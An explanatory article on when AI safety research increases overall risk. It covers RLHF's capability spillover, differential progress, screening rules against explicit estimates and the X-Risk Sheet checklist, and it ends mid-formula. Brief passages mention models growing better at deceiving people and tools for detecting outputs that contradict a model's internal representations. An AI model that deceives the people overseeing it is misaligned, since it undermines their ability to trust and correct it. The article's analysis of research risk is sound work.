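# Rules and Estimates for Judging Whether a Safety Research Project Increases Risk

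## What it means for a safety project to increase risk

Research that aims to reduce a danger can also increase it. In 2022 a team at OpenAI made the language model GPT-3 follow instructions more reliably by having people rank its answers and training it toward the ones they preferred. The same training made the model more useful, and a more useful model earns more money and attracts more investment.

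The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the RLHF model's 1.3 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters chose the RLHF model's answers about 85 percent of the time. Some people who work on AI safety count RLHF as a success, since models now do more of what their users intend. Others think it helped start a commercial race toward systems that nobody knows how to make safe.

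Biologists faced this problem earlier. A virologist who alters a pathogen to learn how it might cause a pandemic may help others prepare a vaccine, but may also create a new threat. From 2012 to 2026, US policy used the category "dual-use research of concern" for life sciences research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. In both fields, funders, laboratories and reviewers have to decide which projects should go ahead. They can apply fixed rules or try to estimate each project's effects.

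### Harm compared with what

A project is net harmful if it leaves total risk higher than it would have been without the project. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A project's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a laboratory publishes a training method that a competitor would have published four months later, the counterfactual impact is roughly a four-month head start, however important the method is. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have produced the same result, and it reduces a project's benefits as well as its harms. A researcher who excuses a contribution to capability because others were about to make it has to apply the same discount to any safety gain that others were about to make.

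People arguing about particular projects often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the project raises capability at all, whether it raises capability more than safety, and whether it increases total risk.

RLHF raised capability, at least if capability includes people's ability to get what they want from a system as well as the range of things the system can do. A capability increase that results from safety work, intended or not, is a capabilities externality. A sizeable externality does not by itself show that a project increases risk, because the project may help safety much more.

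Whether a safety project increases risk depends on differential progress, which means progress on protective knowledge relative to progress on dangerous capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers a case in which automating AI research speeds up everything at once. The result is a net benefit if defences and safeguards gain more than dangerous capabilities do, and a net harm if capabilities outpace safeguards. The paper adds that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure.

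Total risk also includes dangers that have nothing to do with AI. In *Differential technological development* (2015), the charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether faster progress toward advanced AI would raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 2100. It took its risk figures from a survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant put that chance at 19 percent, with 5 points of it due to AI. GiveWell assumed that advanced AI, if it arrived safely, would make the other dangers negligible from then on. Spread evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, the remaining 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year, so each year that AI comes sooner removes about 0.16 points of risk from those other dangers. If twenty more years of preparation would halve the risk from AI, from 5 percent to 2.5, each year of preparation lost adds 0.125 points. On these numbers, speeding up AI without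 any accompanying safety work slightly reduces total risk.

This result depends heavily on how dangerous AI is compared with other risks. If AI were as dangerous as everything else combined, the same assumption about preparation would make faster progress harmful, and one commenter on the post, Brian Tomasik, thought AI was closer to ten times as dangerous. Still, the exercise shows that a project can raise capability, do nothing for safety and, on some assumptions, lower total risk. A project may also help safety more than capability but increase risk, if a modest gain in capability is all a company needs to release an unsafe system.

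Risk is also only one part of value. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of slowing down a technology that carries a very small risk but would greatly improve the lives of people now alive. Slowing it reduces risk but may still be a bad idea.

### How safety work can add to risk

A safety project can increase risk most directly through technical spillover, where a finding meant to improve safety improves AI systems in general. Safety and capability are hard to separate. According to the textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*, a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers, but the same reasoning ability may make it better at deceiving people. Schmied (2026) notes in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that people once worried about spillover from RLHF and now worry about it from interpretability (the study of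 what goes on inside a model) and from tests of what models can do. The main reason to doubt this worry is replaceability. AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to look for techniques that improve their products, and when a safety researcher finds one only a little before they would have, the spillover is small.

Safety work can also bring a dangerous system into use sooner by fixing faults that make it a poor product, such as a chatbot's tendency to insult its users. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that RLHF did this for ChatGPT, making it polite enough for customers, governments and the press. In his account, ChatGPT's success then helped to set off a heavily funded race toward artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Which Future?* (2026), he calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies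 pay for it to serve their business, and he argues that it speeds up the arrival of abilities that are dangerous whoever controls them.

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) illustrates the general form of this worry with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands would help her climb higher and so fall farther, which means a bystander who cares about her should withhold it. The same reasoning applies to AI if a system is certain to fail at some point, if failures get worse as it grows more powerful, and if a safety measure postpones the first failure until it is more powerful. The argument is valid, but one can reject the premise that failure is certain. The argument also assumes that an early failure would stop the system from becoming more powerful, as an early fall ends the climb. AI developers may well patch the system after a small failure and carry on, in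 which case withholding the safety measure gains very little.

Safety work can also increase risk by drawing money and talent into AI development. The essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that people who warned about superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. Schmied likewise says that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be the largest effect that safety work has had on risk, in either direction. It is a weaker argument against a project starting today, because those laboratories already exist.

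A different argument concerns who adopts the results. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* is a 2026 forum post whose title uses the field's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Its thesis is that safety research without regulation favours reckless developers, and it has four premises:

- Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract investment and use their own models to do research.
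- Cautious developers move more slowly than reckless ones, since testing takes computing power and a failed test can mean retraining.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

When regulation is weak, each new safeguard that researchers show to be necessary slows the careful companies but not the others. The gap grows with each safeguard, so the leading developer is more reckless than the leader would have been if the research had been weaker. If research and regulation are both weak, careful companies are only at a slight disadvantage, and luck or a breakthrough can still put one of them ahead. If research is strong and regulation is enforced, everyone slows down. The author therefore wants more money for policy work, preferably without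 cutting research budgets.

Two other studies are relevant, though neither observed real companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind in a simulated race made people more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. A careful company that loses ground might likewise become less careful. In the mathematical model of competing developers in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidising a developer often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but can often be harmful if it is only somewhat more so. Helping the more careful competitor is therefore not always safe.

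The forum post suggests that the premise that caution is slow may be the weakest of the four. Business customers may prefer safer suppliers, and safety research may make testing cheaper. Schmied regards the worry about slowing safety-minded developers as "somewhat falsified" now that Anthropic, which the post treats as a cautious company, has taken the lead. The argument also applies more narrowly than the post's title suggests, only to costly safeguards that a company can decline. Reckless companies also adopt methods that pay for themselves, such as RLHF, so this objection doesn't apply to those methods, but the objections about spillover and early deployment do.

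Some safety research produces information that people could misuse. Such research can create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Which Future?* began as a talk with a section on specific viruses that could cause pandemics. All of the material was public, but Nielsen left it out of the published text because he saw no good reason to collect such details in one place. However, a paper that repeats what anyone can look up may add little risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accounts for this by defining harmful capability uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from an AI model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. Its review of the literature found a serious shortage of experiments that measure this uplift, so for many kinds of misuse the size of the advantage is a guess.

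Well-informed people disagree widely about the net effect of safety work. Schmied also lists political polarisation and false reassurance from weak safety work as possible harms. He tentatively estimates a chance of about 60 percent that AI safety work has been net positive so far. Nielsen fears that much of the alignment staff at OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the odds of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

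### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

The standard source for the idea that research should favour protection over danger is *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It argues that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential will probably be broken somewhere, and that for the most destructive technologies a single violation could be fatal. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed differential technological development, the strategy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He called a development neutral for security if it helps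 attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it first. Later writers extended the principle to ideas and then to developments of any sort, which led to the broader term differential progress.

Applying the principle requires knowing which technologies are protective, which is often unclear in advance, as Nielsen (2024) shows in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. For example, Bostrom's own paper lists superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, on the grounds that it would help against other risks such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and he wonders whether the judgement simply depends on which danger people are discussing at the time.

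Nielsen's other examples are less tied to fashion. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter attacks. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or give companies and governments a new way to control them. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, but Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. Even vaccines, which Nielsen thinks are protective on the whole, can help an attacker who has immunised his own side. He reports that thoughtful people often find the answer in such cases obvious but disagree about what it is.

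Nielsen accepts that flame-retardant building materials and better aircraft engineering are protective, but the long-run effects of new technologies are hard to judge, and the principle is meant to help with that. He recommends that independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds regularly reassess each line of work. A funder who follows that advice still needs a way to reach a verdict at each reassessment.

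### Screening rules and explicit estimates

A screening rule is a fixed test of a project's observable features that clears the project, blocks it or sends it to review without weighing its total effects. In his 2025 essay, Nielsen poses a "litmus test" that could serve as one: does the work make AI companies more central and powerful, or does it build capacity elsewhere in society? He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always the better contribution at the margin. A reviewer could often answer the question by looking at who employs the researcher and who will use the results, without forecasting when superintelligence will arrive.

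An explicit estimate is a stated calculation of a project's expected benefit and harm, with a number for each factor. GiveWell's model is only a partial example because it has no figure for how much a faster arrival would raise the risk from AI. Its result is instead a break-even value, the value of an uncertain factor at which expected benefit equals expected harm. With the survey's figures, one year of speed-up breaks even if it raises the risk from AI by about 3.3 percent of its starting level. For readers who expect a larger rise, the model implies that the speed-up's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

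Estimates of this kind depend on how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats an irreversible loss of control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The value of a month of safety research would then be the amount by which it lowers the hazard from that point on.

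Most real procedures fall somewhere between pure rules and pure estimates. A rule can include a number. For example, a funder might review any project that it expects to raise scores on a standard capability test by more than 2 percent. An estimate can be combined with a cut-off, as when a funder calculates each project's benefit and harm and refuses any project whose benefit is less than twice its harm. A useful question about any procedure is how much of the weighing someone did in advance for all projects, and how much is left to do for each one.

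Every procedure along the range can produce false clearances, which let a net harmful project go ahead, and false blocks, which stop or delay a project that would have done net good. With the same information, a stricter threshold produces fewer false clearances and more false blocks, so the choice of threshold depends partly on which error would do more harm. That varies by project. A false clearance can do lasting harm because a published method or a released pathogen is so hard to take back, but a false block can also do irreversible harm if the project might have prevented a catastrophe.

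## When a simple rule beats a calculation

A fixed rule can give better verdicts than a careful calculation, even though the calculation uses more information about the project. The extra information may be unreliable, or the calculation's mistakes may be more harmful than the rule's. In decision theory, the better procedure is the one with the lower expected loss. To find a procedure's expected loss, multiply the expected number of false clearances (projects approved that should have been blocked) by the harm of each, do the same for false blocks (projects blocked that should have been approved), and add the two results.

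In an invented example, a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 10 would do net harm and 90 would do net good. A screening rule blocks 8 of the harmful projects and 18 of the good ones. Case-by-case estimates block 6 of the harmful projects and 5 of the good ones. The rule leads to 20 mistakes and the estimates lead to 9. The table counts each good project blocked as one unit of loss and adds two crude policies for comparison.

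| Procedure | False clearances | False blocks | Loss if a false clearance costs 20 | Loss if a false clearance costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening rule | 2 | 18 | 58 | 28 |
| Case-by-case estimates | 4 | 5 | 85 | 25 |
| Block everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Clear everything | 10 | 0 | 200 | 50 |

Switching from the estimates to the rule avoids 2 false clearances but adds 13 false blocks, so the rule does better when a false clearance is more than 6.5 times as bad as a false block. If a false clearance is 20 times as bad, the rule does much better, despite making more than twice as many mistakes. If it is 5 times as bad, the estimates do slightly better. Above 36 times, blocking every project does better than either. Anyone who defends a rule because a single bad project could be catastrophic has to explain why the same reasoning does not justify blocking every project.

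The break-even point also depends on how common harmful projects are. If only 2 of the 100 were harmful and each procedure kept the same error rates, the rule would not beat the estimates unless a false clearance were more than about 35 times as bad as a false block. Two funders could therefore agree about how bad each error is and still choose different procedures, because one thinks most safety work is harmless and the other shares Nielsen's fear that much of it is harmful.

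Using the average damage per project can also mislead. Suppose one of the ten harmful projects would do 100 units of damage and the other nine would do 5 each, for an average of 14.5. Calculated with that average, the loss is 47 units under the rule and 63 under the estimates, so the rule looks better. But a rule written for familiar dangers may well miss the one project that is dangerous in a new way. If the rule misses that project and a minor one, while the estimates miss four minor ones, the loss is 123 under the rule and 25 under the estimates.

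### Cheapness and predictability

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards, when it decides what was reasonable. An explicit estimate is usually made before the project starts, but it resembles a standard because somebody has to work out the answer afresh for each case.

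Working out which conduct is harmful takes time and expertise. Whoever writes a rule does that work once, while the people who apply a standard do it again for each case, so a rule takes less work per case when many similar cases come up. A rule is also easier to obey because people can find out beforehand what it requires, and Kaplow expects them to follow it more closely for that reason. A biologist who knows that a board will review every experiment of a certain type can design around the danger at the start, instead of spending a year on work that the board then stops.

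These savings can decide which method is better. In the invented example, when a false clearance counts as a loss of 5 units, the estimates come out 3 units ahead over 100 projects. That advantage disappears if preparing an estimate adds 0.03 units more loss per project than checking a rule.

The usual objection to rules is that they are overinclusive and underinclusive, meaning they forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct. Writing a good rule also takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile only if the same kind of case keeps coming up, and in AI safety it may not. The methods that Schmied says people worry about have already changed once, so a rule naming particular methods might soon be out of date. Predictable rules are also easier to evade, because a researcher who knows the threshold can aim just below it.

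Kaplow separates when a rule is set from how complex it is. A tax code, for example, is fixed in advance and very detailed. So saving effort and being predictable are reasons to decide in advance, but they do little to show that the rule should be simple.

### Scarce data

The best argument for simplicity comes from statistics. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the success of simple rules of thumb with a standard formula for the error of a prediction method:

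total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method's predictions are from the truth on average, across the data samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part that no method can predict. A flexible method has low bias, since it can fit almost any pattern, but it also fits accidents in the data, which gives it high variance.

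Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched those 30 days better, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. They then invented a location whose true temperature curve they knew. There, a curve too simple to match the true one made better predictions than a highly flexible curve that could have matched it exactly.

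Methods that ignore information can predict better on real data for the same reason. Tallying, for example, counts the clues for and against and weights them equally. Gigerenzer and Brighton report comparisons on 20 data sets between tallying and multiple regression, the standard technique for finding the weights that best fit past data. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. On average, regression fitted the known cases better, but tallying was more accurate on new ones. Earlier work suggests that tallying does well when the clues explain no more than half the variation in the outcome, when there are ten or fewer cases per clue, and when the clues overlap.

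An estimate of a research project's net effect depends on many adjustable quantities, and there are few past cases to set them by, so the estimate will vary a great deal depending on who sets them. GiveWell's verdict on faster AI progress, for example, reverses when a single input changes. A rule based on one or two fixed features cannot vary in this way. If the rule removes more variance than it adds in squared bias, its errors will be smaller than the estimate's.

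Gigerenzer and Brighton describe every heuristic as a bet on its environment, and they give a case in which the bet fails. The heuristic take-the-best compares two options on the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and ignores everything else. In one artificial environment, it had no bias but still predicted worse than a more elaborate version of itself because its variance was higher.

An estimator can also reduce variance without ignoring information, by starting from the typical effect of similar projects and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. If the starting point is sound, this does at least as well on average as ignoring the evidence, but nobody has a well-founded figure for the typical effect of a safety project. Still, a rule repeats its bias every time it is applied, whereas the errors of independent estimators partly cancel out. For example, a rule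 that wrongly treats all interpretability work as harmless will misjudge every harmful interpretability project.

### Self-serving reasoning

The person who estimates a project's effects is often the person who wants to carry it out, and a long calculation gives that person many chances to bias the result. Suppose the ratio of a project's benefit to its harm is the product of five uncertain factors, and an honest calculation puts it at 0.5, so that the project does twice as much harm as good. An enthusiast who raises each factor by 20 percent gets about 1.24 and approves the project, though all five figures may look reasonable. A rule leaves less room for this bias if it was written before anyone knew which projects it would affect, and if it depends on facts that an outsider can check. Even honest estimates can mislead, because the projects that score highest in a large batch tend to be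 the ones whose estimates erred in their favour, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

But people can also bend rules in their own favor. A researcher can describe an experiment so that it falls outside the restricted category, and an institution can define the category to exclude its own work. A written calculation has the advantage that critics can see which factor they reject and substitute their own figure. A funder can also ask someone with no stake in the project to make the estimate. The risk of self-serving reasoning is therefore at least as good a reason to use independent assessors as it is to use rules.

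### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people predict better by thinking a case over or by putting the facts into a formula. The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996) appeared in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons, using 21 factors such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences. For each man, he counted how many factors were favourable or unfavourable, giving every factor the same weight. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions about parole.

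Paul Meehl's 1954 book, quoted at length in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives results for two psychiatrists who predicted whether men would succeed on parole. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the tally. Their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the tally. If a parole board had followed the psychiatrists instead of the tally, a slightly smaller share of its releases would have gone wrong, but a much larger share of its refusals would have been mistakes. The psychiatrists also left an unknown number of cases undecided, so we can't tell from these figures which method had the lower expected loss.

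Extra information often failed to help the experts. At the University of Minnesota, counsellors predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students after interviewing them and reading an eight-page form and several test results. A clerk predicted the same grades using only each student's high school rank and an aptitude score. The clerk's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, where 1 would be a perfect match. The counsellors' predictions correlated at 0.35 and 0.69. In another study that Meehl reviewed, counsellors who saw a formula's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the formula, although this result was of borderline significance.

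Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons of formulas with experts, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more so. He did not think this justified a sweeping conclusion, partly because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from psychosis.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that a formula can predict better than human judges even when its weights are not well chosen. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated at 0.19 with teachers' ratings of the same students years later, though only 23 students had comparable committee ratings. An equally weighted sum of test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48 with the teachers' ratings,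 over 111 students. Dawes and a colleague then chose the weights at random 10,000 times, fixing only the direction of each factor, and the resulting formulas had an average correlation of 0.39.

Dawes explains this by saying that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease in which doctors examined tissue samples, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

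The largest test is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average than experts at predicting health and behaviour. In all 136 studies it covered, the experts had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. By the count in Grove and Meehl, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8, where "clearly" means a gap roughly as large as 60 percent correct against 50. Experience made little or no difference to how the experts compared with the formulas. Formulas with fitted weights did better than plain sums, which somewhat weakens Dawes's case for equal weights. Since about half the studies were ties, the safest reading is that a formula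 is rarely worse than an expert and usually cheaper.

### What this evidence shows about research projects

A formula that adds up 21 factors is itself a calculation, so these studies don't show that rules beat estimates. The formulas were distinctive because researchers applied them in the same way to every case and checked them against known outcomes, such as which men in Illinois had failed on parole. Nobody has a comparable list of past safety projects marked "net good" and "net harmful". Dawes says that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor before they do better than equal ones, so a ten-factor model of research projects would need at least 150 past projects with known results.

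When a method has no track record, an analyst who uses it to pick the factors for one project, guess their values and adjust them until the answer looks sensible is doing much the same thing as the prison psychiatrists. The numbers make the judgement easier to criticise, but they don't give it the track record of a tested formula. A screening rule written without outcome data has no track record either.

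A scoring rule can still predict well when its inputs are partly guesswork. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which a researcher predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The researcher's scale used 30 ratings, many of them impressionistic, with weights assigned by judgement from earlier studies. It correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 percent for the hospital's psychiatrists. This is some reason to prefer a standard scoring sheet, filled in the same way for each project, to a new model every time.

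A scoring sheet works only if the people who write it know whether each factor should raise or lower the score. Dawes's randomly weighted formulas did well because he had fixed the directions in advance, and good grades are clearly a favourable sign in an applicant. But people often disagree about the direction when they assess research projects. Close ties to a leading AI company make it more likely that someone will use a safety method, which counts in the project's favour, but by Nielsen's litmus test those ties count against it. If the direction is wrong, applying the factor consistently repeats the same error across projects.

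Dawes discusses a decision for which no one had outcome data. In 1974 the Denver police wanted new ammunition, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those qualities, and weighted the qualities equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The chosen bullet stopped people more reliably than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and all sides accepted it. The method only partly applies to research projects, because it is much harder to measure how many months a paper brings forward a dangerous capability than how deep a bullet goes. Dawes also notes that only eight bullets remained after the researchers ruled out those that another bullet matched or beat on every quality, so the choice of weights mattered less than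 it might seem.

Critics told Dawes that a high correlation doesn't show how serious each kind of error is. He answered that most social choices are comparative. For example, a university with a fixed number of places needs only to rank its applicants. That answer also applies to a funder with ten grants to award. But a review board with no quota can block any number of projects, so even with a perfect ranking it must still choose a cutoff. To do that, it needs to judge how much worse it is to clear a project wrongly than to block one wrongly.

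## Rules for screening AI safety projects

People who write rules for AI safety research usually consider wrongly approving a project much worse than wrongly blocking one, so their rules lean toward caution. Some rules apply when a researcher chooses a method, others when someone argues for a risky project, and others when results are ready to publish.

### Avoid improving general capabilities

The best-known rule is that safety researchers should avoid capabilities externalities. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for it in their 2022 series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, and Hendrycks and Mazeika turned it into a procedure in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The researcher measures whether a method advances a safety goal, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, and whether it also improves general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.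 In the lenient version of the rule, a project passes if it improves the balance between safety and capability. In the strict version, it must also leave general capability roughly unchanged. A method that helps safety a great deal and capability a little would pass only the lenient version.

The rationale is that greater capability can harm safety as well as help it. Many researchers already work on capabilities, so a safety researcher who joins them adds little that they would not have done themselves. And if a safety score rises only because models have become more capable, ordinary AI progress would have raised it anyway.

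The rule works well for anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary photographs also tend to be better at flagging strange ones, so a researcher could report "safety progress" just by building a better classifier. Under the rule, a project gets credit only for doing better than this trend predicts. Even extended to perfect accuracy, the trend predicts a detector that would rate a strange image as more anomalous than an ordinary one only about 88 percent of the time. Most research in the area extracts a better warning signal from a finished model without changing the model's abilities.

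RLHF fails the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika object specifically to training on people's preferences about tasks such as summarising and writing code, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest modelling lasting human values, such as wellbeing and friendship, instead. Researchers still disagree about RLHF's effects, so it is unclear whether blocking it would have been a mistake.

Hendrycks and Woodside exempt capabilities specific to one application, such as climate modelling. They also accept that safety work might one day require some gain in general capability, which would then be easier to justify. In 2022 they thought this was not yet the case, and they listed a dozen areas where a careful researcher could avoid externalities. Some of those judgements may be out of date. Hendrycks found at the time that interpretability was having no impact on capabilities research, but Schmied's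 2026 list includes interpretability among people's current worries about spillover.

### A checklist for authors and funders

Measurements come too late for a funder, who has to decide before the researcher has built anything to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, which authors can fill in without any results. The part on capabilities asks them to explain how the work helps safety more than capability and to name one way it could bring dangers closer. It then asks four yes-or-no questions:

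- Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it improve general abilities such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions?
- Among people, does skill at the task go with general cognitive ability or education?
- Does it improve safety by way of advancing other capabilities?

No single answer is enough to judge whether a project increases risk, so the sheet is best used to decide which projects need a closer look. Since authors have a stake in the answers, a funder could have someone else fill it in, and could require the two measurements before renewing a grant.

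### Truthfulness

Making a model truthful combines three goals, not all of which count as safety research under the rule. Accuracy means getting things right. Calibration means stating the right amount of confidence, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are correct 80 percent of the time. Honesty means that a model's output matches what it internally represents as true. Raising accuracy advances general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

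The choice of measure can hide the difference between correcting a model's confidence and teaching it more facts. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of questions correctly but states 90 percent confidence every time. One team corrects its stated confidence, while another teaches it more facts and leaves its stated confidence unchanged. The table gives the Brier score for both results, a common measure of probability forecasts in which lower scores are better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

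| Model | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 0.25 |
| Confidence corrected | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| More facts taught | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 0.17 |

The team that taught the model more facts improved the Brier score more, although it did nothing to correct the overconfidence. Hendrycks therefore recommends measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy directly. That helps, but in this example the gap also halved when the model learned more facts. A researcher who wants to show that a calibration method passes the rule also has to show that accuracy did not change.

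Honesty research is harder to classify. A tool that detects when a model's output contradicts its internal representations could expose deception, but Hendrycks notes that it could also uncover hidden knowledge, which someone might use to improve the model's performance. Even calibration has some commercial value, since customers can rely more on a system that signals when it is guessing. Calibration and honesty are closer to pure safety properties than accuracy is, but neither is completely separate from capability.

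### Robustness that makes products more valuable

Robustness means working reliably under unusual or hostile conditions. Whether robustness research passes the rule depends on the kind of model. Training an image classifier on deliberately misleading pictures sharply lowers its accuracy on ordinary ones, so that work passes easily. But Hendrycks reports that misleading examples written by people seem to improve language models' general ability, so similar work on text might fail.

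A more difficult case is a method that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged but makes a driverless car reliable enough to sell. It passes because the rule measures technical spillover and ignores demand for the product. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that the commercial value of safety could hasten dangerous AI, but they think this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same worry would apply even to talking about AI risk, since that could also attract investment. This is a fair objection to banning all commercially useful safety work, but it doesn't show that the effect is small for every project. If Nielsen is right about RLHF and ChatGPT, the effect can be very large.

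Robustness can also become a capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines", so that 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three, and they treat each added nine as a valuable safety gain. If an AI agent must complete 100 steps in a row without an error, and errors are independent, two nines per step give it a 37 percent chance of finishing and three nines give it a 90 percent chance. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent would now usually complete the whole task. Anyone who applies the rule to agents should therefore measure performance on whole tasks.

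### Demand overwhelming arguments

The 2023 forum post *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* proposes a rule for people who see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Under this rule, they would refuse any project that deliberately advances AI capabilities unless the case that it helps safety is overwhelming, not just convincing. The post compares such projects to theft, which most people think is occasionally justified but only on very strong evidence.

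There are two main arguments for caution about safety projects that may advance capabilities. First, capability work brings money, publications and prestige, so people try harder to find arguments for it than against it. A plausible argument for such a project is therefore weak evidence that it is worth doing. Second, any group can go ahead without the others' consent. If ten groups independently consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will do it.

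The rule does not define how strong an overwhelming case must be, but the relative harm of the two possible errors implies a threshold. If wrongly clearing a harmful project is 20 times as bad as wrongly blocking a good one, a project should go ahead only when the chance that it is net harmful is below 1 in 21, so its supporters need to be more than 95 percent sure that it isn't. If wrongly clearing a project is 5 times as bad, they need to be about 83 percent sure. Someone who is 60 percent sure should refuse in both cases. Understood this way, the rule requires an explicit estimate of the chance of net harm and sets a strict cut-off for it.

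The rule is most useful against vague claims about a capability overhang, which is a gap between what existing systems could do and what people have so far got them to do. Some safety researchers favour closing such gaps early to avoid a sudden, surprising jump later. The post's counterargument is that closing a gap means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, this technique was known mainly to a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon. Once it became widely known, AI laboratories trained their models to use it. Under the rule, a researcher who wanted to publicise the technique early would have had to show that avoiding a later surprise was worth more than delaying the capability.

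Tests for dangerous capabilities are a bad fit for a rule that requires projects to show their benefit in advance. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an evaluator has to get the best possible performance out of it and may find new ways to improve that performance. The benefit is information, and nobody can show beforehand that it will be worth having. A strict reading of the rule might block the test, but a more sensible reading would allow it and restrict who sees the methods.

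The post is partly a reply to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF who thinks that safety research contributes only a small part of total AI progress. The authors answer that small boosts compound, so that a little extra progress now can bring catastrophe much closer. One commenter pointed out that this does not follow if progress is exponential. When capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to itself (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*), a boost that multiplies it by 1 + *b* brings every later milestone forward by

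ln(1 + *b*) / *k*

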